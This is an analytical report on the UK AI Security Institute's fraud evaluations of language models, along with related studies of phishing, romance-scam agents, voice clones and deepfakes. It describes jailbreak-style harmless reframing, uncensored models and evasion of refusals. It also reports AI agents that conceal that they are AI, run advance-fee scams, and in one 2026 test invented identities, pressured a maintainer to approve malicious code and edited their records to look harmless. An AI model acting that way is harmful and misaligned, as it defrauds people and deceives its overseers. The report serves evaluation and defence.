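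### What the stages leave out

The fraudster posing as a chief executive also needs a bank account to receive the money, preferably in someone else's name, but AISI's lifecycle has no stage for obtaining one.

Crime script research treats moving the stolen money as central. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) reviews 19 studies of different online frauds and finds three elements in common: communicating with the victim, recruiting people to help, and using money mules, who let criminals pass money through their accounts. One script it describes, for phishing, has ten steps, starting with the formation of a criminal group and ending with the members spending the money. AISI's fourth stage ends when the victim hands over money or information, and its two remaining stages cover avoiding detection and finding more victims.

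This looks like a real weakness, because fraud may well depend on money mules. Banks and their partners disrupted 12,438 of them in 2025, according to UK Finance. Recruiting a mule is largely persuasion, which a language model might be good at. Meta's framework is otherwise vague about scams, but it lists laundering as a capability to watch. AISI may cover mules under planning, which includes gathering tools, but its published definitions do not mention them.

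AISI's offender types have a similar gap, since the only group among them consists of "collaborative technical operators". BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud prevention technology, write in a foreword to the UK Finance report that criminal networks also run scam compounds staffed by trafficking victims. People in these compounds follow instructions, many perhaps working in a foreign language, and could gain more from AI than a small team of specialists.

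### The expert workshops

Mai and colleagues held structured workshops with law enforcement experts and with policy officials who specialise in fraud and cybercrime. At each one, the researchers explained the task and presented drafts. The group discussed problems and decided which changes mattered most.

The experts reviewed the six stages and checked whether the points where AI might help matched their operational experience. They assessed whether the three scenarios were priority threats and covered a range of victims and methods. They also suggested constraints for each type of offender and later worked on the prompts and scoring rules.

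This is definitely better than a threat model that AI researchers invent by themselves. Cornish warned in 1994 against grouping crimes through "armchair speculation", and the workshops are a reasonable safeguard against that.

But the experts know best the frauds that victims report and police investigate, so they could underestimate the importance of a type that rarely leads to an investigation. Mai and colleagues don't give the size of the panels or describe any disagreements, so readers cannot tell how many people gave their approval or how varied their experience was. They also don't mention bank investigators, victims or former offenders among the participants. The scripts that Leclerc and Morgenthaler reviewed drew on a wider range of evidence, including phone taps, court documents, victims' accounts and 13 online forums where criminals trade stolen data.

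A method based on past incidents can also miss new crimes. All three scenarios assume that the offender must deceive a person at some point, and the engagement stage includes building rapport. If companies let AI agents approve invoices, a fraudster might try to deceive the agent instead, and AISI's stages would need some adjustment. Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 already allows for this, because it covers false representations made to a system "with or without human intervention". Mai and colleagues accept that other kinds of crime may also require changes. An obvious case is the making of abuse images, which need not involve deceiving anyone.

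The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two partial defences against this problem. It starts with the abilities of new models, which lets researchers try to think of crimes that nobody has reported yet. It also says it analyses anonymised records of how people use AI, looking for signs of misuse. This could reveal a new type of fraud before it appears in police statistics, though AISI has not said whether it has found any this way.

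### Why the detailed maps are secret

AISI has not published the most important part of the threat model, the list of places where AI could help at each stage. Mai and colleagues cite "security considerations" and say they limit what they disclose about their methods because the details could enable harm. The concern is reasonable, because fraudsters could use a police-checked list of where AI would help them most.

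The paper includes a rough public version, which matches the six stages to a catalogue of the ways attackers use language models. Companies use the same categories in threat intelligence reports, so in principle a researcher could compare AISI's stages with the misuse that developers find. But the stages fit the catalogue poorly because it comes from cybersecurity. It puts falsification and much of engagement under the same heading, "LLM-supported social engineering". Some of its other categories concern software flaws and malicious code, which have little to do with a romance scam.

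Verified researchers can ask for the prompts, the full scoring rules and the code. They could learn a lot from the prompts, since AISI wrote a set for every stage. Everyone else can see that the institute considered how AI might help someone impersonating a chief executive avoid detection, but they can't see what it concluded.

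## Testing whether language models help with fraud

AISI has described two ways of testing whether AI models help criminals. The earlier method, from its 2025 research agenda, uses single questions. The later one, from the fraud study by Mai and colleagues, uses a long series of prompts that follows a crime from start to finish. Mai and colleagues concluded that current text models give fraudsters "relatively minimal" uplift, but their data support a narrower claim.

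### Single questions about crime

The AI Security Institute and partners elsewhere in government wrote the questions for its earlier test. All were requests for technical help with crime. Some were openly harmful, like the one about hiding embezzlement from auditors, and others were "dual use", meaning someone could have an innocent reason to ask them. The researchers reworded and repeated the questions to enlarge the set.

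Another language model graded each reply as "Substantial", "Unsubstantial" or "Refusal". The agenda doesn't define these grades, but an unsubstantial reply is presumably one that engages with the question but gives little useful information. AISI tells developers about the gaps it finds in their refusal training. The agenda gives no scores for individual models.

AISI listed three limits of its test. It covered only text, measured only compliance, and was "single-shot", meaning each conversation ended after one reply. The last limit is serious for fraud because a romance scammer needs help at many points over several weeks, and most of the requests would look ordinary by themselves. A model could refuse every openly criminal question in AISI's set and still help with much of the scam.

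AISI planned two improvements: replacing the single questions with long-form tasks, and comparing the results with those of people using internet search. The fraud study used long-form tasks but did not include the comparison.

### Tasks of twelve prompts

A long-form task is a fixed series of prompts that follows the stages of a crime. AISI had published the format in late 2024 for evaluating scientific assistants. In the fraud study, each task has 12 prompts, an average of two for each of the six stages from planning to scaling.

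The researchers framed the tasks in two ways, as openly criminal requests and as requests that sound harmless. They also varied the general instructions given to the model before the conversation, to see whether some basic, widely known ways of overriding refusals would work.

Each of the nine scenarios had two framings, which made 18 versions. The researchers tested 14 models: five from Anthropic, two from OpenAI, two from xAI, four based on Mistral's models and one based on Meta's Llama. They ran several models with different limits on reasoning length, which made about 30 configurations, and repeated the tasks with different general instructions. Across all configurations and instructions, they ran each version an average of 93 times, for a total of 1,674 tasks (18 × 93). Each task had 12 prompts, which produced 20,088 responses.

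The study collected a lot of data from at most 216 different prompts (18 versions of each of 12). It shows precisely how these models respond to those prompts, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to others.

### Two scores for each response

Each response received two scores, both on a scale of six levels:

- **Actionability** measures how ready the answer is to use in a fraud.
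- **Information access** measures how far the answer goes beyond what a basic web search would provide.

A refusal scores one on both scales. A score of two means the answer gives roughly what an offender could get from a basic internet search. The AI Security Institute reported that answers scoring four or higher looked ready to use or showed signs of specialised insight.

The two scores can differ a lot. A fluent email impersonating a chief executive might be ready to send but contain nothing the fraudster didn't already know. An explanation of how finance departments check payments might be hard to find elsewhere, but the fraudster would still have to work out how to use it.

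Police and policy experts could not read 20,000 responses, so a language model graded them. The experts supplied examples for each level and scored some responses themselves, which let the researchers compare the model's scores with theirs. The scores agreed strongly on actionability and less well on information access, which is unsurprising because scoring information access requires estimating what somebody could have found with a search engine. Unfortunately, information access also comes closer than actionability to measuring uplift. Mai and colleagues accept that some high scores may be grading errors.

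### What the models scored

Most responses scored low. On actionability, 88.5% were at level one or two (94% credible interval: 88.3% to 88.7%) and 5.6% reached level four or above. On information access, 67.5% were at level one or two (interval: 67.2% to 67.8%). A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the statistical model is right.

These intervals are narrow because there are so many responses. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, crimes and grader, which is surely much larger than a fifth of a percentage point.

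On information access, 67.5% of responses were no better than a basic search, but the other 32.5%, or about 6,500, were better. Although few of these were ready to use, the scale was meant to detect help beyond what the web offers, so the result is less reassuring than it looks.

The overall percentages also depend on which models the researchers chose, how often they ran them and how they framed the tasks, so these averages don't describe any real offender's experience. Anthropic's models account for 17 of the roughly 30 configurations because the researchers tried most of them at four reasoning settings. If every configuration ran equally often, more than half of the responses came from Anthropic's models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least helpful model in the study. Half of the tasks used the openly criminal framing, which an offender would probably abandon after the first few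 refusals.

### Which factors made the difference

Mai and colleagues used a statistical method called ordered logistic regression to separate the effects of the model, the framing, the type of fraud and the type of offender. The method suits these scores because the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from a refusal to a vague answer may be much bigger or smaller than the step from level five to level six, so averaging the scores can give misleading results.

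The regression treats each response as having some underlying amount of helpfulness, with five cut-points that divide it into six levels. For any level k, it assumes that

log(odds of scoring above k) = sum of the effects − cut-point k

where the odds are the probability of scoring above k divided by the probability of scoring k or below. Each factor adds to or subtracts from the sum, and the regression estimates by how much while holding the others constant. The researchers also allowed some factors to interact, so that framing, for example, could matter more for one fraud than another.

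They then compared the factors by their "span", the difference between the largest and smallest effect. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the span gives how many times greater the odds of a higher score are at the largest effect than at the smallest.

| Factor | Span, actionability | Change in odds | Span, information access | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.82 | about 120 times | 2.98 | about 20 times |
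| Framing | 2.86 | about 17 times | 3.00 | about 20 times |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | about 7 times | 1.01 | about 2.7 times |
| Type of offender | 0.35 | about 1.4 times | 0.19 | about 1.2 times |
| General instructions to override refusals | 0.03 | almost none | 0.04 | almost none |

The same change in odds multiplies the probability of a rare event by more than that of a common one. In a hypothetical case where 5% of responses in the criminal framing scored above a certain level, multiplying the odds by 17 would raise that share to about 47%.

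The choice of model had the largest effect on actionability, while model and framing had about equal effects on information access. The comparison is slightly biased towards showing a larger effect for model, because 14 models are more likely than two framings to include an extreme result.

Every model gave more help when requests sounded harmless. On average, this wording raised the predicted score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 points for information access. The general instructions, which were basic overrides, made no credible difference, but stronger methods were available. Ten days before announcing the fraud results, AISI had published an automated attack that could defeat the best-defended systems.

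The models helped most with CEO impersonation and least with identity theft, which was the most technical of the three frauds as AISI wrote them. When the request was openly criminal, the models almost completely refused to help with identity theft, averaging 1.17 for actionability, compared with 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for CEO impersonation. Refusal training plausibly works less well for social deception because an email asking a colleague to pay an invoice looks the same whether or not the sender is lying.

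The type of offender made very little difference to the scores. Mai and colleagues infer that models respond mainly to what someone asks for, not to how skilled the person seems. That is plausible, but the scores describe only the text of the answer, so they don't show whether novices and experts gain equally.

The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. In a separate regression on six models that can reason before answering, responses with more reasoning gave more help, with coefficients of 0.60 for actionability and 0.57 for information access. But the AI Security Institute wrote in its summary that it found no trend with extended reasoning. The summary may refer to comparisons between models, since the reasoning models were not especially helpful overall. Giving more help could also partly cause the longer reasoning, since a refusal probably takes less reasoning than a full answer.

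OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly lower with web search than without it, though the version with search may have had stronger safeguards.

### Uncensored models

Two of the 14 models were uncensored, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They reached level four or above on actionability in 22.5% of their responses, or about two or three responses per 12-prompt task. This was four times the overall rate.

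The uncensored Llama model had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26 in the harmless framing (interval 3.03 to 3.50), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. Mai and colleagues write that even the most helpful models rarely went above level two, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.26.

The retraining had not removed all of the models' caution. One uncensored model advised the user to be honest while it helped to invent people for dating profiles, but its answer still scored four for actionability. Mai and colleagues suggest that the safety training survives in these models but no longer makes them refuse.

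The data don't support the AI Security Institute's summary, which said that the high-scoring answers came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. Assuming again that every configuration ran equally often, the two uncensored models produced only 6% or 7% of all responses. If 22.5% of those scored high, they would account for about 290 of some 1,120 high-scoring answers, or roughly a quarter.

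AISI may also have counted Mistral's three ordinary models as weakly guarded. But to supply the remaining three quarters, those models would have had to reach level four in more than 40% of their responses, almost twice the rate of the uncensored models, which seems very unlikely. Some of the ready-to-use answers almost certainly came from ordinary closed models, which helped much less often but produced most of the responses.

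The summary also states that safety alignment, "not capability level", determines the risk. The study can't establish that, because both uncensored models were small and all the most capable models still had their safeguards. The study also lacks a clean comparison of one model before and after retraining. It lists no ordinary version of the Llama model, and the uncensored Mistral model comes from an earlier release than its nearest ordinary counterpart.

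Still, a small, free model gave more usable help than the leading commercial ones. This matters for policy because AISI gives priority to risks that the most advanced AI especially worsens. On this evidence, fraud with text models was not one of those risks in 2025, since an offender could get help from any model that would answer and didn't need the best one.

This also weakens the conclusion that uplift is "relatively minimal", which Mai and colleagues limit to offenders who don't make an extensive effort to get around safeguards. Downloading an uncensored model isn't an extensive effort, and AISI itself describes these models as widely available.

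### The missing comparison with web search

Mai and colleagues say in their abstract that they evaluated whether models give help beyond the information typically available on the web. But they explain in their limitations section that they did not measure what people could find by searching without a model, and relied instead on experts' intuition about what a search would turn up.

An expert could overestimate or underestimate how hard information is to find. A detective who has spent years on romance fraud may think that certain facts are common knowledge when a beginner would never find them, or that material is hard to find when criminals post it openly. Without a measured baseline, a score of three on information access means only that an answer seemed better than a web search. The automated grader also agreed less closely with people on this scale.

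A proper test would give the same fraud-planning tasks to two groups, one with an AI model and one with only a search engine, and have experts mark the results without knowing which group produced them. AISI was already paying for a study of this kind on hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026, to measure how AI access affects less skilled attackers. A fraud version would need more care because researchers could not let anyone contact a real victim, but they could use written exercises to test planning, research and writing.

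Mai and colleagues also gave every model the same fixed prompts, which makes the comparison fair. A real offender would rephrase a question after a refusal, ask again or switch to another model. Asking again can be enough. In one example, a reasoning model refused a prompt in one run, citing signs of malicious intent across the conversation, but gave technical details in another.

Fixed prompts can also exaggerate the danger. Police experts helped refine the simulated novice's prompts, whereas a real novice might not know what to ask next.

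### Refusal and inability

A low score can mean that a model refused to help or that it was unable to give useful help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 1.45 probably reflects refusals, because a model that capable can write a convincing love letter.

Refusals by ordinary chatbots provide real protection against fraud, so the low scores are a good sign for those services. However, the scores are not evidence that the underlying models lack the ability to help, and the protection would end if the models stopped refusing.

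Developers can test a model's ability to help with fraud separately from its refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version of its model, made during training without any safeguards, which the company uses in some tests. Running AISI's fraud tasks on such a version would show how much a leading model could help with fraud if someone removed its refusals.

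AISI already does something similar for hacking, where it tests models with some safety filters turned off, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Henrys reports for LBC that one agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Its aim was intrusion, not fraud, but inventing an identity is also the third stage of AISI's fraud lifecycle.

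Refusal rates also vary between releases. Anthropic tested its models on single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time when testers accessed it directly, without the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app. The figure for the older Mythos 5 was 97.09%. With the app's instructions, Fable 5.1 reached 99.53%, so its failure rate was about 11 times higher without them.

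These figures don't isolate fraud, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Opus 5, comes from illegal drugs. They also leave out other safeguards Anthropic applies to its live services. But they show that a newer model is not always more cautious, and that the same model can be much easier to misuse through one route than another. Anthropic's reviewers also found that in longer conversations Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which AISI's long-form tasks are well suited to detect.

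### Models that run the scam themselves

Both of AISI's scales measure what a human offender can learn or copy from an answer, but not how much work the offender saves. Many frauds require little knowledge but a lot of time spent talking to people, most of whom never pay, so AI could help offenders most by doing the talking for them.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Squire, who works for the cybersecurity company F-Secure, tested whether newer models would do this. In the scam, a seller offers free furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. She asked ten models to play the seller, in plain language that didn't mention a scam, and didn't try to defeat their safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to wary.

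Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the simulated buyer paying a fee of $35 or $70 in advance. Eight of the ten models went along with the task in nearly every conversation. When the seller took part, three of the four buyer characters paid between 87% and 92% of the time. The wariest, who wanted to know the seller's identity before sending money, paid 21% of the time. The experiment cost about $18, or 2.5 cents for each payment.

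The models behaved very differently. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Meta's Muse often stopped to warn the buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly ever refused, but in 88 of the 113 conversations where it played the seller, it agreed to take payment only on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never refused and took payment in advance in 78 of 120 conversations. A test that counted only refusals would have rated the two Claude models about the same.

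Models sometimes continued with a scam after recognising it. In 133 conversations, the model playing the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid. In one of these, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture, which did not exist.

The results don't show how many people would fall for the scam. Squire told the buyers that they were in a simulation and designed them to be persuadable. Each model also played both sides, so a high payment rate could reflect a skilled seller or a gullible buyer, and only tests with human targets can show which. A real scammer would also need a marketplace account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

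The experiment does measure willingness well, and its results differ sharply from AISI's. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since Squire's instructions sounded like an ordinary sale and AISI also got more help with harmless-sounding requests. But AISI's models were advising a person who would then have to commit the fraud, while Squire's dealt with the victim directly. A model that would score two for actionability on AISI's scale, because it tells the offender nothing new, could still save that offender hundreds of hours.

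### Newer models and the lack of a repeat test

All the models in the fraud study date from 2025 or earlier. The AI Security Institute (AISI) presented the study as a way to track how the risk changes, and MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reported the results on 27 February. By late October, AISI had not announced a second round, but in the meantime it had published cyber assessments of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. AISI had also said in its 2025 post on future crime that it planned to test consumer apps that edit or generate content.

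A repeat would be most useful for open-weight models, because Mai and colleagues didn't test models that were both highly capable and free of safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the same is roughly true of planning and writing, offenders can now download models about as capable as the best ones in the fraud study, and someone can retrain those models to remove their refusals.

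The open-weight model Kimi K3 would be an obvious candidate. It was the most successful seller in Squire's experiment, taking payment in 99 of its 107 conversations.

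## Impersonation by voice, image and AI agents

In AISI's fraud study, Mai and colleagues tested only text, though they acknowledge that much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images and video. The scores are therefore weak evidence about impersonation. The researchers also scored the models' answers, not the effect of those answers on people. A cloned voice would score low for information access because it gives a fraudster no new information, yet it might persuade a payroll clerk who would have ignored an email, so researchers have to measure whether cloned voices deceive people.

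Mai and colleagues cite a public database of AI incidents, but the reported cases may exaggerate how much AI fraud is visual. Victims can often recognise a fake video afterwards, while hardly anyone can tell whether a chatbot helped to write a love letter.

### AISI's plans for sound, pictures and apps

In its 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute planned to test models that generate sound, images or video, and gave impersonation in scams as an example. Two months later, it announced tests of consumer apps, which need their own tests because their makers may add safeguards that the underlying model lacks or remove some that it has. It also described exercises in which crime experts play the offender and see how much help they can get from a model.

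The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published little work on AI impersonation. By late October 2026, it had announced no tests of voice, image or video impersonation, or of consumer apps, on its blog, though it may have run some privately.

AISI has started work on voices, though. In February 2026, its *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a London company that makes AI voices. The partners plan to study how well people can distinguish AI from humans in live conversation, and how a speaker's perceived identity affects trust and behaviour. Those are the right questions for impersonation fraud, but ElevenLabs says the partnership will last three years, so the answers could take a while. ElevenLabs also sells the technology under study, and AISI did not specify in its announcement who decides what to publish.

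### Phishing emails

The main evidence on deception therefore comes from outside AISI. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away information) on 108 older volunteers recruited through two organisations in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails written by language models. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link.

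The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 18%. The success rate per email was lower, at 4.5% (12 of 268). Meta's model wrote eight of the 12 successful emails, but the emails followed several templates, so its lead may partly reflect what the emails offered (one of Meta's promised free coffee).

Mai and colleagues cite the 11% as the share of volunteers the emails deceived. That is fair if a click counts as deception, but someone who clicks may still not lose any money. The study also had no human-written emails as a baseline, so it can't measure uplift. Heiding and Lermen suggest that the volunteers were unusually cautious because they knew they were in a study about emails. Knowing this could also have made them less cautious, since people who agree to take part in a study may be more willing to open its emails.

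An earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), compared four kinds of email. It divided 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups and sent each group a different kind. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by an AI tool, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

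The AI tool looked up each target and wrote a personal email, while the experts wrote one message for their whole group. So a tailored AI email did about as well as a good general one. Even this is uncertain, because each group had only around 25 people and the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points either way.

The university volunteers had signed up for targeted marketing emails, and the AI tool used details of their work, so the gap between 54% and 11% doesn't show that older people are harder to fool.

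### A week of texting

A longer exchange is a better test of a romance scam than a single email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text each of two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers believed both were human. Both followed a plan adapted from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

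On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the agent (p = 0.007) and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

These percentages correspond to ten people who obeyed the agent and four who obeyed the human. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, on a standard test for paired answers, only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, and an experienced scammer would probably have done better.

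Ten of the 32 people who started the experiment dropped out, some through lack of interest. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The study is good evidence that a model can pass as human for a week with people who aren't expecting an AI, but much weaker evidence that a model is better at this than a professional criminal.

When the researchers revealed that one of the strangers was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight. Some volunteers had been suspicious during the week but accepted the agent's excuses. Experiments in which people are asked to look for fakes may therefore overestimate how many they would notice in ordinary life.

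Automated filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' content filters on 250 invented romance scam conversations, and the filters identified none correctly. One, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of fake tax scams, which are full of threats and demands. Messages in the early weeks of a romance scam are mostly kind, so a filter that checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

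### Cloned voices

Listeners are not much better than chance at recognising AI voices, even when asked to. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that people identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of the fakes. The studies used different recordings, so the difference between 73% and 60% need not reflect better cloning.

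*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), the largest and most recent of these experiments, collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking. The voices belonged to 100 public figures.

| Second recording | Listeners who heard the same person |
|---|---|
| The same speaker on another occasion | 69% |
| An AI clone of the speaker | 59% |
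| A different speaker of similar age and background | 26% |

The first row gives a baseline for how often people fail to recognise a real voice. A clone closed about three quarters of the gap between a stranger's voice and the true speaker's (33 of 43 percentage points). To impersonate a chief executive, a fraudster needs only a clone that resembles the executive's voice about as closely as another genuine recording would.

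In 78% of the judgements, however, the listener could not identify the public figure whose voice they heard. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another listening study, also used unfamiliar voices and warns that friends and partners may be harder to fool. The results therefore apply better to a clerk who has met the chief executive twice than to a mother who gets a call from her son. But the mother may be frightened and in a hurry, unlike the listeners in these experiments.

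Training people to tell AI voices from human ones doesn't seem to help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain activity but did not make them better at identifying AI voices. The survey of AI voices reports only modest gains from training.

### Fake faces on video

People do somewhat better with video, at least when they are looking for fakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers watched clips and decided whether the speaker was really the named person. They accepted 27% of the manipulated clips and rejected 12% of the genuine ones. The share of fakes they accepted ranged from 8% to 32% by category of video, so an overall deepfake detection rate depends heavily on which clips researchers choose.

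Live video calls are harder for a romance scammer to fake than those recordings, and victims often ask for one as proof that the other person is real. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, mostly trafficking survivors whom criminals had forced to work there. Of these interviews, 34 covered AI in detail, all carried out since 2024. The researchers classed face-swapping on brief "verification" calls as routine, meaning that it came up in at least three quarters of those 34 interviews.

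Banks and other companies use a similar test, called a liveness check, when they check a customer's identity by video. The customer has to do something on camera that a fake face might fail to reproduce. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) compares how well different requests work against live face swaps, using six volunteers, two face-swapping tools and 24 false identities. The researchers call it a proof of concept, and six people from one broad ethnic group are far too few to estimate how often such checks would fail with the public.

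Neither video study measured how often a live face swap deceives the other person on a call. This seems the most important gap in this research, because scammers already use the technique, and a successful swap removes one of the few ways a victim can check who they are talking to.

### Lower cost per victim

Most of these experiments ask whether AI is more convincing than a person. The labour it saves can increase fraud even if it isn't, as a simple formula shows:

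expected profit per attempt = (success rate × amount taken) − cost per attempt

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. They describe a scam that takes £5,000 from each person who falls for it.

| | Human labour | AI, equally persuasive | AI, half as persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected take per attempt | £10 | £10 | £5 |
| Cost per attempt | £12 | £1 | £1 |
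| Expected profit per attempt | −£2 | £9 | £4 |
| Victims' losses from 10,000 attempts | £0, because the scam isn't worth running | £100,000 | £50,000 |

In the second case, the success rate stays the same and losses rise from nothing to £100,000. In the third, the AI is only half as good at deceiving people, but losses still reach £50,000. A test that measured only persuasiveness would rate that system as safer than a human scammer.

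Cheaper attempts also make more people worth targeting. Fraud is profitable on average if the amount taken from each victim is more than the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. With human labour, that threshold is £12 × 500, or £6,000. With the equally persuasive AI, it is £500, so people with quite small savings become profitable targets.

Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation for their phishing emails. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. The expected revenue was $1.73 for an email from a human expert and $1.72 for one from the AI tool. But the expert needed 30 minutes per email, while the AI tool needed one minute of a person's time. Compared with earning the average American wage, the expert lost about $31 an hour and the AI user gained about $66.

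The 2.35% rate is a weak point because it comes from legitimate online marketing. At 0.6%, the lowest rate the researchers tried, the American AI user also loses money. They valued the initial work of building such a tool at about $16,000, so a phisher on Russian wages would need to target around 10,000 people to break even at the middle rate.

Insiders from the scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models, and the researchers found no operation that had automated the whole scam. This may be changing, at least for short scams, since Squire's furniture experiment cost about 1.5 cents per conversation.

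Automation could save more labour in long scams. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Because that takes weeks, workers drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. If a model handled these conversations, the operation could keep pursuing those people. Senior staff would probably still handle the final stage, when the victim hands over money, and their time would limit how many people the operation could rob.

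### Agents that will do the work

Costs fall this way only if AI agents do the work instead of refusing. AISI researchers helped create an early test of this, a 2024 benchmark called AgentHarm. It gives an agent 110 harmful tasks, including frauds, and simulated tools to carry them out. The score reflects both whether the agent refuses and whether it completes the steps. Leading models at the time attempted many of the tasks even when no one tried to override their safeguards, and they remained competent when their refusals were overridden.

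Those models are now well out of date. AgentHarm also has no human targets, so an agent can get full marks for sending a message that would not deceive anyone. AISI has since joined an international exercise that tested agents on fraud, which again emphasised method.

More recent tests examine whether an AI system will admit to being one, because impersonation depends on it not doing so. AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine. Only 31% of their questions were direct. In others, they asked about the speaker's life or suggested a video call. People were especially indirect in dating scenarios, presumably to avoid insulting a real match.

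The researchers then asked 17 text models and six speech models these questions. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. A one-sentence instruction to hide it cut the rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found much the same with agents. All eight leading models concealed that they were AI when instructed to. Seven also claimed to be human without such an instruction when this helped them complete the task. Asking "are you a bot?" therefore gives a victim very little protection, because the scammer writes the instructions.

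AISI has also seen an agent try to deceive a real person, during the July 2026 cyber tests. The agents had access to the open internet and took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's account, quoted by Cyber Daily. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

In the most serious case, the agent researched the maintainers of a piece of free software, invented several identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer rejected the code, and one failed attempt is not enough to estimate how often such attempts would succeed.

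### Testing the detectors

If people can't reliably spot fakes, software might do it for them. In February 2026 the Home Office announced a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors, developed with Microsoft, academics and other experts. It is meant to test detectors against realistic cases of fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, including sexual images of children, so that police and companies know where the tools fail.

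A realistic test of a voice-clone detector has to count false alarms, because nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls and 20 use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real callers would catch 19 of the cloned calls. It would also flag about 1,000 real callers, so 98% of its alarms would be false. The bank could use it to trigger an extra security question, but not to block accounts.

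Existing voice checks have a different weakness. Banks use speaker recognition to confirm that a caller sounds like the customer, which is what a clone is made to do. Tang and Groh propose adding a system trained on human judgements, which might reject clones that people would hear as someone else. But listeners in their study heard a different person in 31% of the real pairs, compared with 41% of the pairs with a clone. A system that accurately reproduced those judgements would reject many genuine customers.

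Heiding and Lermen doubt that any detector can judge a message by its content alone, and would rather verify the sender, for example with a digital identity system. On a phone call, the equivalent is to hang up and ring back on a number the company already has, which works however good the voice clone is. This adds a few minutes to each payment, and employers have to let junior staff delay a request that seems to come from the boss.

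## Child sexual abuse material and the law on testing for it

AISI's researchers could safely collect more than 20,000 answers about fraud, because a scam email does no harm until someone sends it. They can't test for CSAM in the same way, because if a tester asks an image model for a picture of child sexual abuse and the model produces one, the tester has made an illegal image.

The tests also have different aims. Fraud tests try to measure uplift. With CSAM, making the image is itself the crime, and the image may show a real child, so a model that refused 99 requests out of 100 would still have failed.

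### Why the test is a crime

In England and Wales, it is an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978 to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, and the term covers photorealistic AI images, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers from AISI and MIT. A separate law on "prohibited images" covers cartoons and other unrealistic pictures. An image can be illegal even if the child it shows does not exist.

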